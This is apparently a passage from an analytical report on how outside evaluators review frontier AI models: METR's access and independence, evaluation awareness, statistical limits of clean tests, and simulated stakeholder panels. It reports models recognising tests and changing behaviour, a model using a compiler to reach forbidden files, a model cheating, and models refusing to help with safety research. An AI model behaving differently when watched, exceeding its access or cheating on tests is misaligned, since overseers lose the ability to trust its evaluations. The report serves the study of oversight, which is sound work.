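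"Plausible" is probably the right word. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. This calculation is crude, and a small change in either figure would reverse the answer. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

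METR's estimate remained very uncertain despite its internal access, and it would not have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark estimate had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

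*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's outside tests had the same limitation. The internal assessment was in one respect narrower than an ordinary pre-release test, because METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

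This comparison does not isolate the value of access, because more time and a different question must account for some of the difference. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the internal assessment for eleven weeks, far more effort than a ten-day test receives, and that work had begun six weeks before METR recorded its view of Mythos 5.2. Still, an outsider with only API access could not have learned the dates and scores of unreleased models or how much computing power went into training, however long the test lasted.

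### Models that recognise tests

Conclusions from testing depend on the model behaving in tests much as it would elsewhere. It may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model might state this recognition in its answer or reasoning, or the only sign might be in its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation awareness would not be a problem for testers if it never changed the model's behaviour.

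The UK AI Security Institute tested whether a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research. The snapshot brought up the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could distinguish tests from real use when the researchers asked them directly.

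A tester who only counts how often a model mentions being tested could therefore miss much of its awareness. The absence of sabotage is weaker evidence than it would be if the model could not tell tests from real use, though the finding does not mean that the snapshot was hiding sabotage.

Access to a model's internals allows a better measurement of how often it acts differently because it thinks it is being tested. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of its automated behaviour tests using interpretability tools, which translate internal activity into something readable. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

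A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the situation as fiction and take risks it would avoid in real life, so those figures do not show that 43% of the results were wrong. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much less confidence the results deserve.

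Apollo Research tested early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken considerable time.

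That was more useful than a reassuring report, since readers might have taken "no flagrant misalignment" as a pass. It also shows how short testing periods make evaluation awareness a bigger problem. Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, or use access to the model's internals to weaken its recognition of a test and see whether its behavior changes, but neither is easy to do in a few days.

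### How much a clean result can prove

Even without these complications, a test in which nothing goes wrong leaves room for rare failures. Suppose that a model fails on a proportion *p* of requests and that a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

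(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. The result is therefore compatible with as many as 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

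In one of thousands of test trials, Fable 5.1 used a compiler to fetch files it should not have been able to see. If a model does something like that once in 3,000 trials on average, a tester who runs 3,000 trials still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. Long tasks make the problem worse because testers can run fewer of them. A tester who saw no failures in 38 trials, the number of tasks METR gave Mythos 5, could rule out only failure rates above about 7.6%.

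Evaluation awareness weakens the bound because a trial provides little evidence about ordinary use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. For example, if a model recognised 43% of the 3,000 trials and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in ordinary use, only 1,710 trials would be informative, and the bound would rise to about 1,750 failures in a million.

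The real loss could be much greater, because a scenario that gives a model a strong reason to misbehave is also likely to look staged. If only 100 of the trials were both tempting and convincing, the bound for such situations would be about 3%, or 30,000 in a million. If the model recognised every trial as a test and changed its behaviour in response, the trials would give no bound.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester who writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times has 3,000 trials, but the model may respond to a given scenario in much the same way every time. In the worst case, the test gives only as much information as 30 independent trials, which would put the bound near 10%.

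Finally, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose the trials leave out a type of request that makes up 1% of real use, such as long tasks in an uncommon language, and the model fails on half of those. It would fail 5,000 times in a million requests, five times the bound. People trying to misuse a model make this worse by searching for requests that the testers missed. Testers can base their trials on records of how people used earlier models, but those records will not include anything that only the new model can do.

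## Whether reviewers are independent enough to be believed

Readers can check parts of an outside review, but they have to trust the reviewer about what it saw in private, which tests it chose not to run and what it left out of its report. They have less reason to trust a reviewer that needs something from the developer, and anyone reviewing an unreleased model needs the developer to provide at least access to it.

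### Four kinds of dependence

The most obvious way for a reviewer to depend on a developer is for money. An evaluator that earns much of its income from one company could lose that income by publishing a damaging report, and its staff will know this even if the company never threatens them. This may change what a report emphasizes without making it false. If a model deceives its user in 3 of 200 trials, a tester could truthfully write either that deception was rare or that the model sometimes deceives people. A tester who hopes for another contract may prefer to write that it was rare.

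Even unpaid reviewers can feel pressure to soften their findings, because an organisation that studies the newest models needs developers to keep inviting it. And even if no reviewer does so, a developer can get friendlier reviews by inviting people who were friendly before. The public would see only sincere, favourable reports and would not know whom the developer had passed over.

A contract may let the developer block, edit or redact a report after the reviewer has reached a conclusion, so even a fearless reviewer can end up publishing something misleading. This problem is the easiest to check, since the developer's rights are usually in writing and the reviewer can disclose them.

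Shared staff and a shared outlook are harder to detect. Reviewers may judge friends leniently or hope to work for the developer. They may also hold the same assumptions as the developer's staff. If both groups worry mainly about AI escaping human control, neither may look closely at how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers, and a second reviewer from the same circle would probably miss those effects too.

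These pressures do not always favour the developer. A charity whose donors fear an AI catastrophe might be tempted to make an ambiguous result sound alarming.

### What developers can edit or remove

METR usually discloses the terms of its reviews, and in 2026 they varied a good deal.

| METR publication | What the developer could do | What METR kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose | Control of the text |
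| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Withhold approval of the post | Freedom to publish anything based only on information that is now public |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Review and edit METR's draft | Final sign-off |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | The right to say that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it |

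OpenAI's terms gave METR the least protection. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave judgments about risk alone. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's main conclusion, that Sol would not fully automate AI research, rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so OpenAI might have been able to block it unless those scores were already public.

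METR tells readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". It still defends the arrangement, arguing that developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay private, and that evaluators can work out how to run such tests before a formal system exists. OpenAI did let some embarrassing findings stand, including how often Sol cheated. But the overall verdict was reassuring, and an informal understanding might not hold if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

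Anthropic published METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 in its own system card. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR therefore endorses the summary, but a reader of the card can't tell whether the draft was harsher. METR (2026) was more open about its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published both the original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on how they differed. Doing the same for system cards would take little work.

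For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. METR's announcement, in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, says the companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control. This division of power is better because a company can protect its secrets without rewriting METR's opinions. But a company could still approve only the evidence that flatters it, which would leave METR making criticisms it could not fully support in public.

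Something similar happened in November, when METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. This is a real concern, since a description of how one laboratory doubled its pace might help another do the same. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping that information secret, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

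METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other scientists could have helped most with this kind of evidence, but they could not see it.

Despite the redactions, METR criticised Anthropic's public claim that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. Brinsa recounts that METR used the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

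### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15 gives more access than any of these. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace, and use of internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

Press accounts of METR's publication rights stress different parts of the deal. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, and his headline says the company will not be able to silence them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both accounts are right, because Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing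 its verdict on a risk but can remove some of the reasons for it.

METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to an unreleased model by a codename. These rules protect METR's access, because a leak would give a developer a good reason to end it. But they also let fewer colleagues challenge a mistaken conclusion before METR publishes it.

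### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR, its money comes from donors such as the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* records that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so no developer could bankrupt it.

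METR does accept free tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for using their models. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens for METR's other research are closer to a subsidy than tokens for testing the supplier's own model, because METR could not do that testing without them. METR describes its free tokens as "significant", and readers could judge the subsidy better if it published the value of the tokens from each company.

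Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a very different relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help other companies use Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would also help evaluate Anthropic's models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads this work, which includes attacking the models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

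Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to do such evaluations, an average of at least $200 million a year each. The $71 million that METR raised would cover about four months of Anthropic's share.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, set out in its October announcement, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

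Whether Accenture meets those criteria depends on how much dependence is too much. It has annual revenue of around $70 billion and could survive without Claude. But part of its business is now persuading companies to adopt Claude and helping them do it, so if its subsidiary Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture could lose sales. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts a related conflict by barring accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

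Anthropic's case for Accenture is that the firm knows how businesses use AI. Accenture can also hire many more people than a charity can, and it has a reputation to protect, though reputation is not a reliable safeguard. The auditor Arthur Andersen had a famous reputation but still approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before collapsing in 2002.

### The case against METR, and the replies

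METR avoids most of the commercial conflict of interest, so its critics focus on its staff and donors. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that if METR had to meet the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

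The financial criticism is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges notes that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly ended its direct tie to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected METR to get the money, but admits that this can't be proved.

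Many of these links involve effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder associated with the movement, and several prominent METR employees used to work there. METR's other donors include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which also have roots in effective altruism.

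It is unclear which way this would bias METR. Donors with a stake in Anthropic might like reassuring reports, while donors who fear AI might prefer worrying ones. The bigger problem may be that METR and Anthropic share an idea of what to look for. METR says it prototyped tying a developer's safeguards to measurements of what its models can do, and many developers have since built their safety policies on that idea. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it is therefore working within a framework it helped create. That makes it well informed, but perhaps not the most likely organisation to notice if the framework is wrong. METR has still been critical at times, and argued in January 2025 that testing before launch is not enough.

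Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. Its size limits how much it can examine, but has less to do with whether it reports honestly. Accenture, by contrast, has plenty of staff but also has a commercial interest.

METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May 2026 it publicly found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. This criticism evidently did not lead Anthropic to cut METR's access, since five months later Anthropic gave it more than ever. METR then found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic said they had not crossed.

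The record is less reassuring about larger disagreements. In all these reviews, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The risk may have been low, in which case a completely independent reviewer would have agreed too. But METR has not had to tell Anthropic that a model's risk was unacceptable, so these reviews can't show how either side would behave if it did. They also provide no evidence about evaluators that were never invited.

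Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists have to trust them not to lie but need not trust their judgment. It is very hard to assess an evaluator that only announces a verdict. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, others can criticize them, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

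Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example. The report included an appendix on methods, though not METR's prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she can. Her remedy works much less well for METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because readers could not see most of the important evidence. They have to trust METR's judgment, so the social and financial ties matter again.

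Gyges makes two suggestions that do not depend on publishing secrets. First, METR could hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be fairly cheap. The conflicts would remain, but readers would no longer have to rely on METR and its critics to describe them. Second, Anthropic could sign a contract that gives an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

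### What happened when researchers changed who paid the auditors

Most of this argument concerns what dependence might do. The best evidence of its actual effects comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

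Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system, which made several changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly.
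- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

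Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

This is strong evidence that auditors can mislead on a large scale when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It is also evidence against relying on professional integrity alone, since the same auditors behaved differently once their incentives changed. A developer that picks its own evaluator and pays it directly is repeating much of the old Gujarat system.

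The trial is less informative about METR, which takes no fee, so a central fund would not change its pay, although developers still choose whether to invite it. METR also publishes detailed reasoning under its own name, while a Gujarat auditor filed readings that few people would ever see. And because the researchers changed several things together, the trial can't show how much either random assignment or repeat measurements would achieve without the other.

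Repeat measurements would be the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy. A second technician can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will sabotage its developer, and competent evaluators can honestly disagree about it. A regulator could not pay evaluators by accuracy, as Gujarat did, because nobody would know the right answer for the most serious risks.

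Narrower claims are easier to check. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 30 of 38 tasks, a second organisation could rerun a random sample of them on the same checkpoint. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors and someone with the authority to assign them. Gujarat had a regulator that could require plants to accept the auditors they were assigned. Few evaluators are able to assess frontier AI models, and a developer can usually decline one it dislikes. The payment reform would be simpler to adopt. Anthropic could put its promised $1 billion into a fund run by someone else, who would decide which evaluators to pay and for what.

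### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedding evaluators is less demanding than the Gujarat reforms. For example, it does not call for someone other than the developer to assign evaluators at random. Four of its conditions directly concern independence, and the two arrangements at Anthropic compare with them as follows.

| Condition | METR | Accenture |
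|---|---|---|
| The developer does not own or govern the evaluator | Met. METR is a separate non-profit | Apparently met, though the two companies run a joint business group |
| Payment does not depend on the findings | Met. METR receives no payment, only access and tokens | Unclear. Anthropic has announced the size of the investment but no terms of payment |
| The developer embeds several organisations | Partly met. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others | The same |
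| Evaluators can publish disagreements | Met for conclusions, but Anthropic can redact evidence | Unclear. Anthropic said in September that many details were still undecided |

METR does well on these conditions, and Accenture's result depends mostly on terms Anthropic hasn't yet announced. But the four conditions don't cover the main worry about either reviewer. Accenture could meet them all and still lose business by criticising Claude, because its commercial interest comes from its own customers rather than from a fee Anthropic pays for the evaluation. METR would have to leave if Anthropic withdrew its invitation, however well it met the conditions.

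Embedding several organisations would help most if they had different backers and different ideas about what could go wrong. Suppose METR, SecureBio and an evaluator with no links to effective altruism all read the same redacted evidence, and each said publicly whether it supported Anthropic's conclusion. If all three agreed, a shared social circle would no longer be a likely explanation, although readers still could not see the evidence and Anthropic would still have chosen the reviewers.

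## How closely simulated stakeholders match real ones

Simulated stakeholders have no financial or personal ties to the company, but their answers are useful only if they resemble what real people would have said. Researchers have had fairly encouraging results using simulations to suggest objections, but much more mixed results using them to estimate what a group thinks. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how much the model knows about the people and how familiar the question is. None of these studies compared simulated stakeholders with real reviewers of an unreleased frontier model, so their results apply to pre-release review only by analogy.

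### How to build a simulated panel

Suppose the company with the tutoring model wants a panel instead of one simulated parent. It must first choose which groups to include, and a language model can suggest some. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, showed GPT-4 a list of stakeholders for a loan application and asked for similar lists for medical diagnosis and hiring. GPT-4 produced more roles than the researchers could use, so they kept four for each. For diagnosis, they chose patients, marginalised patient groups, the system's developer and the healthcare institution. If the company forgets a group, no persona will object on that group's behalf, so a panel of parents might never mention the teacher who has to mark the homework.

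The company then needs a persona for each member, which it can write itself or have a model write. For their student assembly, Fulay and Roy had GPT-4o invent three people who were missing from the discussion, each with an age, income, job, political leaning and life story. They required at least one to have little interest in sustainability, and in a later prompt they told the model not to be "overly polite or positive". The company can also base a persona on a real person by giving the model that person's survey answers or an interview transcript. This costs more but can make the simulation much more accurate.

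*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulated how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, so a simulated panel can at least respond to a policy document. But few parents would read a 200-page system card. A model that reads all of it may raise objections that would never occur to a parent, and miss those that come from watching a child use the product. Sample conversations with the tutor would be a fairer test for simulated parents, and the card would suit simulated specialists. The company should question each persona in a separate conversation, so that one persona's answers don't influence another's.

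Finally, the company shows the same material to real parents, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Suppose they raise 20 distinct objections and the simulated panel raises 30, of which 12 match, so the panel has found 60% of the real objections. To judge that figure, the company could show the material to a second group of parents. If they raise 15 of the original 20, the panel has found 80% as many of those objections as the second group did.

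Someone still has to check the 18 objections that only the panel raised, since each may be a mistake or something the parents overlooked. The eight objections the panel missed deserve even more attention, because one of them could matter more than all the others.

### Simulation as a source of objections

Fulay and Roy built their tool after students at an earlier assembly struggled to play assigned characters convincingly. Employees asked to play outsiders for their company may have the same difficulty. In the new trial, groups of four or five students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their discussion. They then spent another half-hour with the personas the tool generated.

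On what appears to be a seven-point scale, the students gave the tool an average of 6.16 for starting discussion of missing perspectives, 5.61 for usefulness and 5.42 for the questions it wrote. Several personas were local business owners worried about costs, and some groups then proposed questions about how the university's policies would affect small businesses. But the students did not use most of the generated questions.

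Fulay and Roy did not compare the tool with ordinary role-play. They also did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well. The ratings therefore show that the comments seemed plausible and useful to students, who did not belong to those groups.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams that had an AI assistant with teams that did not. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks, and five raters scored each idea. For a chatbot companion, teams listed 96 risks with AI and 80 without it. The raters also found the AI-assisted risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe. For a system that allocates donated kidneys, teams listed 46 risks with AI and 42 without it. There was almost no difference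 in plausibility, but the AI-assisted risks were more unusual.

Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so part of the benefit may have come from helping teams that were stuck. The risks people thought of themselves tended to be longer-term and more societal, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could do. A tutoring company might therefore get a good list of ways its AI tutor could give a wrong answer, but miss how a classroom changes when every child uses the tutor.

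Teams that used the assistant were also less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5). Their reassurance may have been justified, but a tool that makes reviewers more comfortable could also make them less critical. One participant said that team members under time pressure questioned the assistant's suggestions less.

Scenarios written by a model can be plausible and still miss some kinds of harm. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories about 50 kinds of harm that generative AI might do through the news media. The 234 US residents who rated the stories gave them 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.66 for severity. But the researchers had already dropped 11 of the 50 kinds of harm because GPT-4 could not reliably depict them in a story. One was discrimination,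 which they suspect the model's content moderation had blocked.

GPT-4 also covered a narrow range of harms when the prompt didn't list them. When Barnett and colleagues prompted it ten times for harms to well-being, it wrote about mental harm nine times and never about physical harm. Naming each kind of harm in the prompt gave much wider coverage, but the list came from an earlier study in which people had written the scenarios. Newer models may do better, which a developer can check by running the same prompt ten times and counting the different answers.

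Several tools provide more structure. *RiskLens* (2026) describes AHA!, which generates examples of harm to particular stakeholders, and ExploreGen, which generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that also retrieves reports of past incidents related to a developer's prompt. In a study of 42 people, the generated harms helped some participants think beyond their own experience. The paper still suggests recruiting people from the communities an application may affect.

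Tantalaki and colleagues came close to comparing a model directly with people when they had GPT-4 and 251 students answer the same multiple-choice questions about how biased diagnosis and hiring systems might harm different stakeholders. But they pooled the answers, so their tables do not show how often GPT-4 and the students agreed. Most of the students were young and studied technical subjects, and many were answering as patients or job applicants. Like GPT-4, they were imagining other people's views, so even a close match would not have shown that GPT-4 could represent patients' views.

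### How accurately simulations predict people's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested simulations of 1,052 US adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about each person and had it predict that person's answers. They have since revised the study and rerun it with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5.

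| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and sex | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The tutoring company could give a model only demographic facts, such as that it is a 38-year-old mother in Ohio. In this test, that approach did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer.

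The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Conditional Endorsement* still cites. It means that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants did when they repeated the survey, not that 85% of the simulated answers were right. By that measure, Opus 5.5 scores about 87% with interviews and 92% with interviews and surveys combined. But giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds.

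A company could interview a group of parents without revealing the tutor, since Park and colleagues asked people about their lives. With the parents' consent, it could then use the transcripts to simulate reactions to several products. Participants in the study received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A shorter interview might be enough, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

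Simulations were worse at predicting what people did when money was at stake. In five economic games, no simulation that relied on prompts alone did better than assuming everyone made the average choice, and adding interviews and surveys did not help. The tutoring company might therefore learn whether parents would say they supervise their children's homework, but not whether they actually do.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They tested "digital twins" (simulations of particular people) built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, they compared the twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to views on hiring by algorithm. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On a separate measure of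 accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the twins scored 0.748, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

Most of these results came from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but none did better overall, so the problem was not simply that GPT-4.1 was outdated.

Part of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the questions. The General Social Survey covers familiar subjects such as religion, family and politics, whereas Peng and colleagues included many new experiments. They also tested the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

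An unreleased AI product is new almost by definition, so the weaker results may be more relevant. But a parent's reaction to a homework tutor also draws on familiar attitudes to school and screens, which a model may predict fairly well.

Predicting how a population divides is easier than predicting individuals. In a test on European opinion surveys, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 got the direction of differences between groups right 82.9% of the time, compared with 80.9% for Opus 5.5 and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic data. On new questions, about 3% of the answers would have had to move to a different option for Opus 5.5's predictions to match the real results. Both Claude models had a few examples in their prompts.

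That is good enough for a rough picture of public opinion. But if the tutoring company wanted to know whether poorer parents were more worried than richer ones, it might get the direction wrong nearly one time in five. The newer Claude model was slightly worse at this, so the company can't assume that upgrading will solve the problem.

### Whose views a simulation misses

Simulated people tend to be too similar to one another. Peng and colleagues found less variation among the simulated twins than among the real participants in 94% of outcomes. In the study by Park and colleagues, the simulated answers varied 70% as widely as the real ones when the model had only demographic facts, and 87% as widely when it had interviews and surveys.

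Such narrowing can almost erase a minority view. Suppose parents' worry about the tutor follows a bell curve, and the most worried 5% would refuse to let their child use it. If a simulation gets the average right but its spread is only 70% as wide as the real one, about 1% of the simulated parents will be worried enough to refuse. If the spread is 87% as wide, about 3% will. A panel of 100 would then have about one or three refusals instead of five, and the company might dismiss a single refusal as a fluke.

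Simulations can also give a stereotyped version of a group. The digital twins were given hundreds of a person's earlier answers as well as their demographics, but their answers were still closer to those of simulations given only the demographics than to the real person's. Park and colleagues found the same when the model had only a short paragraph the participant had written about themselves. With the full interview and survey, the simulation agreed with the individual slightly more often than with the demographic prediction.

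Simulations are less accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and surveys reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. Detailed information about people therefore often helps, but the company would still have to check each group it cares about. Both studies used participants in the United States, and Park and colleagues used only English, so neither shows how well a model would represent a parent answering in Kiswahili.

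For a review of AI, the twins' most worrying bias was in favour of technology. Their answers were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than those of their human counterparts, and rated targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. A panel with the same bias would probably approve of an AI tutor too easily.

In *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (Deep, Bharadhidasan and Kocaballi, 2025), eight professional designers interviewed "Alice", a simulated restaurant owner, then developed ideas with her and got her opinion of a prototype. They valued the quick feedback but worried about excessive optimism and bias, and thought Alice should complement real users, not replace them. With eight designers and one persona, the study is too small to show how common the problem is, but the designers' complaint fits the larger study's findings.

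Many researchers do not say clearly whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas with language models. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population, and 65% did not discuss whether the personas were representative. Only three studies focused on healthcare populations, and only five mentioned disability. Many of the studies used personas to personalise a chatbot, where representativeness may matter less than it does in predicting opinion. But a company that borrows personas from this research can't assume that they have been checked for representativeness.

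### How much a panel of 100 is worth

A company can simulate 100 parents almost as easily as one, but their answers may contain much less information than answers from 100 real parents, because the same model wrote all the simulated answers. If the model underestimates how much parents worry about screen time, most of the simulated parents will express too little worry.

Suppose that a panel has *n* members, that each member's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*. The error in the panel's average then has the variance

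(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

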